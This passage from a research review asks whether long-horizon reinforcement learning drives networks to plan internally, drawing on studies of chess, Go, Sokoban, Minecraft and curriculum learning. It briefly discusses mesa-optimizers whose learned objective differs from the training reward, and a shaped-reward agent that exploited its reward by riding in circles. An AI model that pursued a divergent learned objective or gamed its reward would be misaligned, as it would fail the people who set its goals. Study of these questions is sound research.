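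Singh and Yee (1994), in *An Upper Bound on the Loss from Approximate Optimal-Value Functions*, worked out how much such errors can cost. Suppose the estimate for every state is within ε of the true value, and let L be the most reward the agent can lose from any state by trusting its estimates. It picks a worse action only if the errors hide the difference. The estimate for one next state can be ε too low and the other ε too high, so after discounting, the mistake costs at most 2γε. The agent is then in a new state, where it can lose at most L again, discounted by γ. So L ≤ 2γε + γL, which gives

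$$L \le \frac{2\gamma\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}.$$

With γ = 0.99, the loss can be up to 198 times the error, and some environments reach this limit. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), an error of 1% can cause a loss of up to 198%. In a task with a single reward of 1, values accurate to within 0.01 therefore do not guarantee any reward.

A smaller discount factor makes the bound look better, but Singh and Yee warn that an agent with a small loss may then have failed completely. For example, an agent that never reaches a distant reward loses almost nothing by this measure.

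Lookahead reduces the damage. If the agent has an accurate model and plans k steps before it consults its values, the errors reach its decision only after k steps of discounting. The bound becomes 2γᵏε/(1−γ) if the agent makes a new plan at every step. If it carries out all k steps before planning again, it consults the flawed values less often, and the limit is 2γᵏε/(1−γᵏ), a formula that appears in *Plan Online, Learn Offline* (2018). For ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the largest possible losses are:

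| Steps of lookahead | New plan at every step | Whole plan carried out first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.98 | 1.98 |
| 10 | 1.81 | 0.19 |
| 100 | 0.73 | 0.01 |

For an undiscounted task of T steps, *Online Planning with Lookahead Policies* (2019) limits the loss to 2T/k times the error in each update of the values, where k is the number of lookahead steps. A given error can therefore cause more loss in a longer task, and lookahead is one way to reduce it. But lookahead requires a good model. The version of the bound in *TD-M(PC)²* (2025) includes the model's errors, which build up over the k steps. More accurate values would reduce the loss just as well, so whether they can replace search depends on how accurate trained networks get.

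### Long games without a search program

OpenAI Five beat the world champions at the video game Dota 2 in April 2019. Two teams of five heroes fight for about 45 minutes. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) gives the length of a game as roughly 20,000 steps, with 8,000 to 80,000 possible actions at each. A network with a memory read the current observation and produced a probability for each action, and the system sampled one. No program searched through possible continuations in training or in play. OpenAI Five won 7,215 of 7,257 public games, but 3,140 of those wins were games the human players abandoned.

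Berner and colleagues first trained the agent with a discount horizon of 180 seconds. Extending the horizon to between 6 and 12 minutes, or up to 5,400 steps, made the agent win more often. They write that agents in this game must execute plans lasting many minutes, but they measured behaviour that pays off minutes later, which a policy can produce without comparing possible futures. The network's memory might still have held something like a plan, so the result shows only that the task didn't need a search program. The reward also wasn't sparse, since the agent earned additional points for things like collecting resources.

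In Go, removing search weakens play far more. AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 DeepMind program, learned by playing against itself with tree search. With search and five seconds per move, it was rated 5,185 on the Elo scale, where a 200-point lead means winning about three games in four. Its network alone, playing the move to which it gave the highest probability, was rated 3,055. At those ratings, the network would win about one game in 200,000 against the full program. However, the network alone was nearly as strong as the version of AlphaGo that beat a professional player in 2015 using tree search.

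Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, tried to build the results of search into a chess network. They took positions from 10 million online games and had the chess program Stockfish 16 analyse each legal move for 50 milliseconds. This produced 15.3 billion estimates of the chance of winning, and would have taken a single copy of Stockfish 8,864 days. A transformer with 270 million parameters learned to predict these estimates. To play, it scores each legal move and picks the best one. It can't just recall positions from its training data, because almost every game soon reaches a new one.

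| System | Elo without a search program | Elo with search |
|---|---|---|
| Ruoss and colleagues' transformer, and the Stockfish setting it learned from | 2,299 | 2,711 |
| AlphaZero | 1,992 | 2,470 |
| Leela Chess Zero, an open-source successor to AlphaZero | 2,418 | 2,858 |

The gap is between 410 and 480 points in all three cases, so the player that searches would score over 90% against the one without search. The transformer also had a rating of 2,895 against humans in fast online games, which Ruoss and colleagues call grandmaster level. Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, think this claim goes beyond the evidence, since online ratings tend to be high and nobody has tested these networks in slow games.

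Networks have improved since. Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Chessformer*, trained one on games that Leela played with search. It has a rating of 2,374 when it picks a move in a single pass and 2,466 when it evaluates the position after each legal move, compared with 2,299 for Ruoss and colleagues' best. The new network improved Leela's search rather than replacing it. With the network installed, Leela's search engine gained more than 100 points over its version with an older network, and Leela went on to beat Stockfish in several tournaments.

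In this research, "searchless" means without a search program. Researchers have found signs of lookahead inside one of Leela's networks, but *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) reports that learned preferences can override this lookahead.

Miłosz and colleagues also measured how well the newest network handles longer forced wins. In a "mate in five", the player can force checkmate in five moves whatever the opponent does.

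| Forced mate in | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles solved in single passes | 99.9% | 98.8% | 92.6% | 77.2% | 58.0% |

The network fails more often on longer puzzles partly because a solution counts only if every move is right. But the first move is also harder to find. Assuming the position after a good first move is a typical shorter mate, the network finds that first move 99% of the time in a mate in two and only about 75% of the time in a mate in five. These wins take only a few moves, while a game lasts about 80, so the network is limited much more by the depth of exact calculation a position requires than by the length of the game.

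### Fewer, longer decisions

Another way to do without search is to shorten the chain of decisions. Sutton, Precup and Singh proposed *options* for this purpose in 1999. An option is a skill with a set of situations where it can start, a policy for carrying it out, and a rule for when it stops. In DoorKey, "fetch the key", "open the door" and "go to the green square" would reduce dozens of steps to three decisions. If each skill lasts k steps, a task of T steps takes T/k decisions. Choosing among skills is called *temporal abstraction*.

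A combination lock with four actions and 20 steps has 4²⁰ ≈ 1.1 trillion possible sequences. With four skills of five steps each, there are only 4⁴ = 256, assuming the skills include the right five-step sequences. The saving comes entirely from knowing which of the 4⁵ = 1,024 possible five-step sequences to leave out. If every one were a skill, the agent would again face 1,024⁴ ≈ 1.1 trillion plans.

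Skills also reduce the loss that value errors can cause. The agent uses its value estimates only once every k steps, so its loss relative to the best it could do with those skills is again at most 2γᵏε/(1−γᵏ). In the earlier example, ten-step skills reduce this limit from 1.98 to 0.19 without any ten-step search.

Park, Frans and colleagues (2025), in *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, tested how much the number of decisions matters when data is plentiful. They began with a combination lock with 256 to 4,096 positions in a row. At each position, one of two actions moved the agent forward and the other sent it back to the start. The agents learned from recordings that covered every position evenly, so they did not need to explore.

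Ordinary DQN bootstraps from the next position, as in the five-square corridor. The researchers compared it with a version that adds up the rewards from n = 64 steps before it consults an estimate:

$$r_0+\gamma r_1+\dots+\gamma^{n-1}r_{n-1}+\gamma^{n}V(s_n)$$

In a lock with 4,096 positions, the modified version of DQN passes value back from the goal in 64 jumps instead of 4,096. As the lock got longer, ordinary DQN's performance fell faster than the modified version's. Both versions matched their training targets about equally well, but ordinary DQN's values were much further from the truth. Its errors grew with distance from the goal because each estimate inherited the errors of the ones after it. Bigger networks and slower learning barely helped.

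The main experiments used four simulated robot tasks: walking a humanoid through a giant maze, moving eight cubes with an arm, and solving two button puzzles. The agents had to reach many different goals and were rewarded only for reaching them. They learned from 1 million to 1 billion recorded steps. Four standard methods were tested, one of which only imitated the recordings. None could solve all the tasks even with a billion steps, and all four failed completely at moving the cubes. A network with 591 million parameters improved some results but still didn't master the tasks.

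Adding up rewards over several steps helped on many tasks. Splitting the policy into one part that chooses a subgoal and another that heads for it helped on a different set of tasks, including the eight cubes. Park and colleagues' method, SHARSA, does both. It generates several possible subgoals that resemble the recordings, picks the one with the highest stored value, and has a second network carry it out. Only SHARSA and a close variant made real progress on all four tasks, and no method mastered all four.

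The method learns to copy the recordings over short stretches, so it relies on them being close to optimal over those stretches. *Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that shortening the horizon can discard information an agent needs to identify the best policy. A skill that is good enough on average may rule out the best sequence of actions.

### Long skills inside a pretrained network

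Designers don't always have to supply the skills. Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues looked for them inside networks trained mainly to predict an agent's next action (*Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*, 2025). The training data showed agents in a grid world, or a simulated four-legged robot, visiting coloured places in some order, but did not include their goals. In the grid world, a simple classifier could still identify an agent's current subgoal from the network's activations.

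The researchers then froze the network and trained a second one, the metacontroller, to steer it. The metacontroller produces a matrix U that changes the activations e in the middle of the network:

$$e \leftarrow e + Ue$$

The metacontroller also has a switch that either keeps the current U or changes it. During this training, the metacontroller had access to whole recordings, but they had no labels showing where one subgoal ended and the next began. The changes in U still lined up almost perfectly with the changes of subgoal. Each setting of U made the frozen network carry out a long stretch of behaviour, such as walking to the blue location.

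The test tasks used longer sequences of places, in orders that had not appeared in training, with one reward for completing the whole sequence. GRPO, an RL method that developers also use on language models, trained the pretrained network one action at a time. Random sampling from the network succeeded only about once in a million attempts, so GRPO had almost no rewarded attempts to learn from and failed. Kobayashi and colleagues' alternative, *internal RL*, trains a policy to choose the metacontroller's settings, each of which lasts until the switch changes it. Internal RL reached a high success rate, while none of the other methods tested learned the tasks within a million attempts.

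One of those methods was a version of internal RL that chose a new setting at every step. It also started with a high success rate compared with GRPO, but improved little from there. So besides making the first reward easier to find, the long skills left fewer decisions to divide the credit among.

The tasks suited the method because the researchers built them from subgoals already in the pretraining data, and they caution that the setting is controlled. The result is interesting for the alignment argument because the network learned to represent goals many steps away just by predicting actions, without a sparse reward, and nothing in the experiment requires it to have compared possible futures.

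### Is choosing a skill a kind of search?

Whether value functions and learned skills replace search depends on how the agent uses them to choose what to do. In internal RL, the policy maps the history so far directly to a skill, so it is as reactive as a policy that chooses single actions. SHARSA is closer to search because it compares several subgoals, each a future state the agent might reach, but it looks only one subgoal ahead and relies on a value function to estimate what follows. An agent that used a model to chain skills into plans and compared those plans would be searching in the full sense.

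Skills greatly reduce the computation needed for that kind of search. The 256 plans in the lock example are few enough to check one by one. A model's errors also have fewer steps over which to build up, as with MAC's ten-action predictions. A network with too few layers to search through thousands of movements might be able to search through a handful of subgoals. Long tasks could therefore favour internal search after all, but the search would be shallow, with large steps, and would emerge only once training has produced good skills. Such a network would still rank predicted outcomes, which is what worries alignment researchers.

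### Rare positions and changed goals

The bound on value errors assumes good estimates in every state, but training mostly improves them in states the agent visits. AlphaGo Zero was surprisingly slow to learn ladders, which are among the first things human beginners learn. In a ladder, one player chases a group of stones diagonally across the board, and a single stone far away can determine whether the group is captured. Reading out the moves one by one reveals the outcome, but a network that judges the position without search has to connect stones on opposite sides of the board.

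Training a network through play without search can also leave such gaps unfixed. Miłosz and colleagues trained their chess network further by having it play itself without search. The share of mates in four that it solved rose from 77% to 81%, but its playing strength rose by at most about 17 Elo points. In nearly all the newly solved puzzles, the network had already ranked the right move second or third. It learned none of the solutions to which it had originally given a probability below about 5%. It rarely tried those moves, so it had little chance to learn that they won. A search program can examine an unlikely move and discover its value before playing it.

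Changed goals are a more basic problem. If the reward moves, as with the green square in DoorKey, most stored values become wrong, and an agent without a model has to learn new ones from more experience.

One remedy is to make the goal an input, so that the network learns a value for every combination of state and goal. Park and colleagues' robots worked this way and could pursue a new goal without retraining. But the network then has far more values to learn. The small DoorKey world has about 7,200 states, and therefore 52 million state-goal pairs. Park and colleagues also left out test goals that might have required the robots to go beyond their training data. Skills adapt more easily, because "fetch the key" is useful for many goals, but something still has to put them in the right order. In Kobayashi and colleagues' experiments, that took further training on the new tasks.

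## Do game-playing networks trained on final outcomes learn to plan?

Networks that learn the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban by trial and error form plans and act on them, even though nobody gives them a model of the game or a search program. The evidence for this is now quite detailed, but whether long tasks or late rewards cause it is much less clear.

### Better play after standing still

Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, trained a type of network they called a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC). Each layer keeps a separate memory for every square of the board and updates it using the memories of neighbouring squares. The main version, DRC(3,3), has three layers and runs through them three times before each move. It also carries its memory from one move to the next.

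The network's training set had 900,000 levels, each with four boxes and four targets. After a billion steps, it solved 99% of levels it had never seen. A large network without memory solved 96%, a smaller one 92%, and an agent with an explicit model of the game 84%.

Guez and colleagues tested whether the network behaved like a planner, without examining its internals. In one test, they forced it to stand still for up to ten steps at the start of a level to see whether it could use the extra time to compute. This improved its success rate on medium-difficulty levels by about 5%. Waiting provides no new information, so the improvement must come from the extra computation. A simpler recurrent network, whose memory wasn't laid out like the board, didn't improve.

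But most training levels needed little computation. To find harder levels, the researchers trained a DRC with one layer and one pass per move, and erased its memory after every move. It still solved about 95% of the easy levels. The medium levels are those this network failed ten times.

### Reading a plan off the board

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied the internals of a DRC(3,3) network that solved 97.3% of new levels. They counted it as planning only if it formed plans, evaluated them by predicting their consequences, and acted on them.

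They guessed that the network might store its plan as labels on individual squares, and tested two kinds of label:

- the direction from which the agent will next step onto the square, or "never"
- the direction in which the agent will next push a box off the square, or "never"

They looked for these labels with *linear probes*, which compute a weighted sum of a network's activations for each possible label and pick the label with the highest sum. Each layer of this network has 32 numbers per square, so a probe for five labels has only 160 weights and could hardly solve the puzzle by itself.

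In the second layer, the probes for box pushes scored between 0.91 and 0.93 for all four directions, on a scale where 1 means no misses and no false alarms. Probes given only the contents of the square scored 0 for three directions and 0.31 for the fourth. Adding the eight surrounding squares raised the scores for "up" and "down" to only about 0.4.

The labels form connected routes from boxes to targets when drawn on the board as arrows, so Bush and colleagues could watch plans develop from one pass to the next. Routes grew forward from boxes and backward from targets, several at a time, until they met.

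The network also changed some plans before the agent acted on them. In one level, it first planned to push a box down a corridor, which would have cut the agent off from another box and its target. Over the next few passes, it replaced this plan with a longer route. In other levels, it first planned to push two boxes to the same target, then redirected one of them. When the researchers added a wall across a planned route, the network found a way around it. When they removed a wall to open a shortcut, it only sometimes changed its plan.

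### Does the network use the plan?

A probe can find information that the network never uses. To test this, Bush and colleagues designed levels with a short route and a long one, where the agent normally took the short one. They then edited the plan by changing the activations g at chosen squares:

$$g_{x,y} \leftarrow g_{x,y} + w_k$$

Here w_k is the set of weights a probe uses to detect label k. The researchers added the weights for "never" along the short route and the weights for the appropriate direction at the start of the long route. The edit counted as a success only if the agent solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they made the same edits with random weights of similar size.

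| Layer edited | Agent walks the long way | With random weights | Agent pushes the box the long way | With random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| Second | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| Third | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The labels affect what the agent does many steps later. Success rates with random weights varied a lot, but some random edits probably worked just by disrupting the short route.

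The researchers also examined copies of the network saved every million steps during the first 50 million steps of training. The better the probes could read a copy's plan, the more additional levels that copy solved when made to wait five steps before acting. The copies that gained most from waiting also tended to be those whose plans became more accurate during the wait. This makes a direct connection between probe accuracy and the benefit of waiting more likely, although both might simply increase as a network improves.

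### How the plan gets built

In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) studied their own DRC(3,3). Their probes predicted at least 90% of box moves 50 steps in advance. On hard levels, editing the plan could redirect a box in at least one of the three other directions in 82.5% of cases.

The agent often walked in a circle at the start of a level, although every step reduced its reward. Its plan improved about 60% faster per step during these circles than at other times. When the researchers forced it to wait for six steps first, about 75% of the early circling disappeared. Training had apparently favoured using moves to gain time for extra computation. In Hanna and Corrado's model, an optimal policy never delays a reward to do more computation, but this network couldn't find the best move immediately.

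Taufeeque and colleagues doubted in 2024 that the network was searching. They found one plan that changed over time, but no set of competing plans with a value attached to each. They stated this conclusion with low confidence.

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, then worked out much of the mechanism from the network's weights. Each layer has 32 channels, and each channel holds one number per square. Many of them represent a direction of movement, so a high number in a "right" channel means that a box on that square will go right. The network builds a plan as follows:

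1. It activates a few squares next to each box and each target, as the possible beginnings and ends of routes.
2. Its weights extend these routes one square at a time, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. The weights for going straight are larger than those for turning, so routes turn mainly when something is in the way.
3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative activations. The same weights spread these back along a blocked route and erase it, which lets an alternative take over.
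4. If two routes for a box compete, each suppresses the other until the stronger one wins.

Erasing the memory of the 59 channels that store routes reduced the success rate by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. The researchers found the same main components in four more networks they trained separately.

Both lines of work found that the agent stores its plan square by square, and that the plan controls the agent's actions, improves with more computation, and grows from both ends. The two lines of work aren't fully independent, because Adrià Garriga-Alonso is an author of all three papers.

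This is internal search by the definition used here, though an unusual kind. The network represents several possible routes, and the weights that extend them contain part of a world model, because they encode where a box ends up after a push. The competition between routes also removes much of the doubt from 2024. But the network doesn't calculate how much reward each route would bring. The activations don't record a route's length, and shorter routes usually win, but only because they connect to the target first. Taufeeque and colleagues used this to make the agent choose the longer of two routes.

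They conclude that the network is a mesa-optimizer, as Hubinger and colleagues defined it in 2019. Its criterion for choosing routes does differ from the training reward, which penalizes every step, although the difference is harmless in this game. However, the network's narrow objective amounts to connecting boxes to targets, which it does even on boards where Bush and colleagues had removed the agent.

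### Lookahead in a chess network

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied a much larger network, the one that suggests moves in the chess program Leela. They ran it without Leela's search. The network is a transformer with separate activations for each of the 64 squares, so the researchers could test which squares affected its choice of move.

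For each puzzle, the researchers made a small change to the board that altered Leela's answer but hardly affected a weaker network's. They ran Leela on both boards and copied one square's activations from the changed-board run into the original-board run. Replacing the activations of the square where the player's second move would land had an unusually large effect. In the tenth layer, it reduced the odds of the correct first move enough to turn a 50% probability into 13%. Among the other squares not directly involved in the first move or the change to the board, replacing the activations of even the most sensitive one would on average reduce 50% only to about 37%.

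The network also has a component that passes information from the landing square of the player's second move back to that of the first, through one of about 1.5 million such connections. In over a tenth of the puzzles, cutting this one connection was enough to lower a 50% probability of choosing the correct move to 18% or less. A simple probe could also predict the player's second move with 92% accuracy.

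These puzzles were far from typical. Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 and kept the about 22,500 that Leela solved and the weaker network didn't. In 83% of the puzzles they kept, the opponent's reply landed on the same square as the first move, usually to capture a sacrificed piece. The effects were weaker in the rest. The results show that Leela looks ahead in some difficult positions, but not how often it does so in a normal game.

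Search also requires comparing alternatives, so looking ahead along one line of play is not enough. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) reports evidence that the network considers several lines and processes information up to seven moves ahead. Its look-ahead behavior varies greatly with the position.

*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* repeated the tests on 8,648 puzzles where one of Leela's earlier layers favoured the right move but the final output didn't. The lookahead worked much as it did in the solved puzzles. Later layers then shifted the choice towards safer moves, and 87% of the lost solutions involved a sacrifice. When the researchers adjusted the activations to counteract this preference for safety, the network found the right move in 71.7% of the puzzles.

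Leela is weaker evidence than the Sokoban networks about what outcome rewards produce. As in AlphaZero, the part of the network that chooses moves learns to imitate a tree search, and only the part that estimates who is winning learns directly from the result of the game. The network may therefore have learned to look ahead because it was trained to imitate a search that does.

### Was it the length of the task?

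In Sokoban, networks that can plan need more planning time for longer tasks. Bush and colleagues built levels where the obvious first push blocks the entrance to a corridor with another box at the far end. To solve at least half of these levels, the network needed no waiting steps when the corridor was 2 squares long, two when it was 10, and three when it was 14. Taufeeque and colleagues also found that waiting helped more on levels with longer solutions.

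The network's planning can also fail when routes are long. On simple zigzag levels, it succeeded on boards of up to 15×15 squares but failed on all larger ones, no matter how long it waited. In the later study, making the weights that extend routes 1.4 times as strong helped longer routes persist and allowed a network to solve a 40×40 level.

All of these tests use networks that have already learned to plan, so they reveal little about why training produced planning in the first place. Sokoban combines several possible causes:

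- **Permanent mistakes.** One bad push can make a level unsolvable, so the agent has to rule it out in advance.
- **New levels.** The agent can't memorize solutions. Variety also seems to make learning easier. Networks that trained on only 1,000 levels did worse even on those levels, and Guez and colleagues suspect that a larger set includes more easy levels to start from.
- **A suitable network.** A DRC's memory has the same layout as the board and lasts from one move to the next. This isn't essential, since Bush and colleagues found preliminary signs of plans in a network without memory, which built them up from layer to layer. But they found weaker evidence in a DRC that played a version of Pac-Man, where the plans seemed to reach only as far as the next pill or ghost.
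- **Frequent rewards.** The agent gets 10 for finishing a level, but also 1 for each box it puts on a target, and it loses 1 for removing a box.

The horizon wasn't very long either. Half of the training levels have solutions of 30 steps or fewer. Guez et al. and Bush et al. both used a discount factor of 0.97, which gives a horizon of roughly 33 steps. The reward of 10 for finishing is therefore worth about 4 from 30 steps away and less than 0.5 from 100. These networks learned to plan on tasks that gave regular feedback and were much shorter than making a diamond in Minecraft or winning a game of Dota 2.

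None of these studies varied the length of the training levels' solutions while keeping everything else the same. A useful experiment would train identical networks on four sets of levels, covering each combination of short or long solutions and an agent that can only push boxes or can also pull them to undo mistakes. Each set would have the same number of levels and boxes, and the discount factor would be close enough to 1 for distant rewards to matter.

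The most informative of the four sets would be the long levels where the agent can pull boxes and the short levels where it can't. Plans should appear in the network trained on the first set if length drives planning, and in the network trained on the second if permanent mistakes drive it. The researchers would have to look for plans by editing them, as Bush and colleagues did, because the benefit from waiting is an unreliable measure. In the network that Taufeeque and colleagues trained, this benefit slowly shrank on medium levels late in training, possibly because the network got better at deciding when to pause on its own.

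A second experiment could test the effect of late rewards by giving the agent the same total reward, but only at the end of each level. It should compare networks that solve the same share of levels. Otherwise, a network might lack plans only because it rarely reached the reward and so learned little.

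## Do shaping, curricula and demonstrations weaken the pressure to search?

Systems that master long tasks rarely learn from the final reward alone. OpenAI Five earned points for collecting resources, DreamerV3 for each of 12 milestones on the way to a diamond, and the Sokoban networks for each box on a target. *Heuristic-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Cheng, Kolobov and Swaminathan, 2021) notes that AlphaStar, a program for the strategy game StarCraft II, began by imitating people. AlphaGo Zero learned only from wins and losses, but it played both sides, so every game had a winner.

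The alignment argument assumes a learner trained without shaping, curricula or demonstrations. If these aids let reactive policies succeed, real training may create less pressure towards internal search than the argument implies.

### Rewards for progress

*Shaping* means adding rewards for progress, and it can go wrong. In 1998 Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but didn't penalize it for riding away, so it rode in circles near the starting point.

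Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of shaping that avoids this. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds the following to the reward for moving from s to s′:

$$F = \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

The agent loses on leaving a state whatever it gained by entering it. If the potential is zero at the end of the task, the additions over a whole attempt sum to −Φ(start), whatever the agent does. Every policy's score shifts by the same amount, so the best policy stays the best. Ng and colleagues also prove that, without knowing more about the world, a designer can't be sure that any other kind of added reward will leave the best policy unchanged.

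In a lecture on *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Klassen (2016) gives an example without discounting where each step has a reward of −1. If a step forward earns a bonus of 3 and a step back has no extra penalty, going forward and back earns 2 − 1 = 1, and the agent can repeat this forever. If the shaping reward is instead the change in a potential that rises by 3 with each step forward, the step back has a reward of −4, and the round trip totals −2, the same as without shaping.

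The ideal potential is the optimal value function V*. Let Q*(s,a) be the most reward the agent can expect after taking action a in state s. The expected shaped reward for that action is then

$$r + \gamma V^*(s') - V^*(s) = Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s),$$

which is 0 for the best action and negative for any worse one. In the five-square corridor with γ = 0.9, a step right from square 3 earns 0.9 × 0.9 − 0.81 = 0, and a step left earns 0.9 × 0.73 − 0.81 = −0.15. An agent that looks only one step ahead therefore acts optimally, however long the corridor is.

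A designer who already knew V* would not need to train the agent, so potentials used in practice are rough guesses. For a grid where moves succeed 80% of the time, Ng and colleagues used the negative of the distance to the goal divided by 0.8. Wiewiora proves in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner with shaped rewards makes the same updates as one that starts with the potential as its value estimates. Shaping therefore amounts to giving the learner a rough value function in advance.

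The learner also has to make use of it. Cheng and colleagues point out that an algorithm with a long discount horizon still explores as though it had to work out distant consequences for itself. They therefore lower the discount factor from γ to λγ, with λ between 0 and 1, and make up for the missing future with a guess h of the value of the next state:

$$\tilde r = r + (1-\lambda)\gamma\, h(s')$$

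With γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.9, the discount horizon falls from 100 steps to about 9. During training, λ rises towards 1, so the agent relies less and less on the guess.

The guess doesn't have to come from a good policy. In a corridor of ten positions, the values of random play let the agent find the best policy with half the original discount factor. A short-sighted policy earned more than random play, but its values weren't enough for the agent to do the same. The values of random play worked because they put the states in roughly the right order.

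*The Influence of Reward on the Speed of Reinforcement Learning* (Laud and DeJong, 2003) describes shaping as a way to shorten the *reward horizon*, the number of decisions an agent must make before it gets accurate feedback. The amount of experience their algorithm needs grows exponentially with the reward horizon but doesn't depend on the total number of states. For the silent safe, the reward horizon is six digits, so the learner has a million sequences to compare. Rewarding each correct digit cuts the horizon to one, so the learner compares ten options for each digit.

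### How much do the aids help?

Laidlaw and colleagues tested whether the effective horizon predicts the benefit of shaping. They made 77 shaped versions of their 33 MiniGrid worlds, using potentials based on the distance to the goal, the number of open doors and the number of objects the agent had picked up. The distance does not account for obstacles, so in DoorKey it can draw the agent towards the dividing wall when the key is in the opposite direction.

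The predicted and actual changes in training time correlated at 0.48 for PPO and 0.35 for DQN. A formula that ignores all rewards beyond a planning window did worse for PPO (0.20) but better for DQN (0.70). The effective horizon therefore explains only part of shaping's effect. The comparison also leaves out worlds that an algorithm could solve only with shaping, which are the most relevant here.

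Laidlaw and colleagues also started PPO from pre-trained policies in 82 of the BRIDGE environments. The Atari policies imitated recorded human play, and the Procgen policies had been trained on 500 other levels. The researchers recalculated the effective horizon using the pre-trained policy instead of random play, and they report that the new horizon accurately predicted the change in training time.

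The silent safe shows why even a modestly accurate starting policy helps so much. A pre-trained policy that enters each correct digit half the time would open the safe once in 64 attempts instead of once in a million. After a correct first digit, it would succeed once in 32 attempts, so the effective horizon drops from 6 to 1 + log₁₀ 32 ≈ 2.5, even though the task is just as long.

### Learning the end first

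A single demonstration can be enough if the learner can restart the task from any point in it. Salimans and Chen (2018), in *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration*, started their agent in front of the first key, so that it needed only one jump to score. They moved the starting point back to the ladder, then to the skull, and so on, each time at least 20% of attempts matched the demonstration's score from the current starting point onward.

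The first test of working backwards was on a combination lock with two actions and N steps. Random exploration takes on the order of 2ᴺ steps, and working backwards on the order of N². For N = 20, that is about a million steps compared with 400. At each stage, the agent has only one new decision to learn, because it already knows what to do afterwards.

In Montezuma's Revenge, the demonstration scored 71,500 points in 15 minutes of play, and the trained agent scored 74,500. The agent collected extra diamonds and used a key that Salimans and Chen hadn't known reappears after a while. But its average score fell to about 10,000 when each action had a 25% chance of repeating. Human scores also fall under this kind of disturbance, though less. The drop suggests that the agent had learned good responses along a narrow route, rather than a general way of working out what to do. The method failed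 in Gravitar and Pitfall.

### Starting from human habits

Demonstrations can also give an agent habits to build on. In *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022) trained a Minecraft agent at OpenAI on about 70,000 hours of online video. The videos didn't show which keys the players pressed, so the team recorded some players' key presses and used them to train a network to infer the actions in the online videos. A second network then learned to predict each action from the frames before it.

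The goal was to make a diamond pickaxe within ten minutes. The agent was rewarded for each item on the way, but when trained with RL from scratch it earned almost no reward. Even chopping a log takes 60 attack actions in a row, the same kind of obstacle that led Hafner and colleagues to change the game. When RL started from the video-trained network, the agent got as far as building furnaces. When the network had also trained on videos of the early game, the agent made iron pickaxes in over 80% of games, found diamonds in almost 20% and made a diamond pickaxe in 2.5%. Human players did these in 57%, 15% and 12% of games, respectively.

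RL could also erase skills the agent would need later. The agent had seen players smelt iron, but it could earn no reward for this until it had gathered the materials, and by then it might have forgotten how. Baker and colleagues therefore penalized the agent for moving too far from the video-trained policy. Without this penalty, it got stuck on the early items.

This agent played without a program that searched through possible futures. But the players in the videos had presumably planned, and an agent can learn the results of planning by imitation without learning to plan. It might also learn something closer to a plan, since Kobayashi and colleagues found representations of subgoals in networks trained only to predict actions.

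### From short problems to long ones

A curriculum can also lengthen the task in stages. In *H1*, Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues (2025) did this with school mathematics problems for a small language model, Qwen-2.5-3B Instruct. They linked problems so that each answer was needed for the next, and rewarded only the final answer. In one example, a babysitter's pay of $10 is used to set the price of a wallet at $100. The buyer is still $5 short, and that 5 becomes the number of pages in a letter. The last problem is to find how many pages the letter's writer produces in a year.

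The model first trained on single problems, then on chains of two, and so on up to five. Three other models trained with the same amount of computation, one only on single problems, one only on chains of five, and one on a random mixture of lengths.

| Training | 1 problem | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.8% | 35.1% | 20.1% | 6.7% | 3.6% |
| Single problems only | 86.8% | 37.1% | 21.4% | 6.7% | 3.9% |
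| Chains of five only | 82.7% | 43.4% | 20.4% | 3.2% | 1.5% |
| Random mixture | 82.8% | 12.7% | 2.0% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Curriculum | 86.0% | 58.5% | 36.4% | 18.8% | 9.8% |

If mistakes on each problem were independent, a model that solves 82.8% of single problems would solve 39% of chains of five. The untrained model solved only 3.6%, so chains must require something more, such as keeping track of earlier answers. The curriculum improved this ability, while training on single problems hardly did. On chains of six to eight problems, longer than any in training, the curriculum model did better than the untrained model when each had 128 tries.

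To explain the result, Motwani and colleagues analyse a simplified learner. Let q_j be its chance of getting step j right if all earlier steps were right. Its chance of earning the reward on a task of T steps is then

$$s_T = q_1 q_2 \cdots q_T.$$

The signal-to-noise ratio of an update is proportional to N·s_T, where N is the number of attempts. If every q_j is 0.5, N has to grow exponentially with T to keep this ratio constant. At T = 20, only about one attempt in a million succeeds.

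With a curriculum, the learner moves on only when its chance of getting the newest step right reaches 1 − ε. To succeed at the whole task with probability c, it needs ε to be about ln(1/c)/T. Near that point, most attempts succeed and the learner learns mainly from the rare failures, so N only has to be proportional to 1/ε. For c = 0.5 and T = 20, 1/ε is about 29. The total amount of training is polynomial in T as long as the gradients don't shrink too fast. A reward for every correct step gives the same rate.

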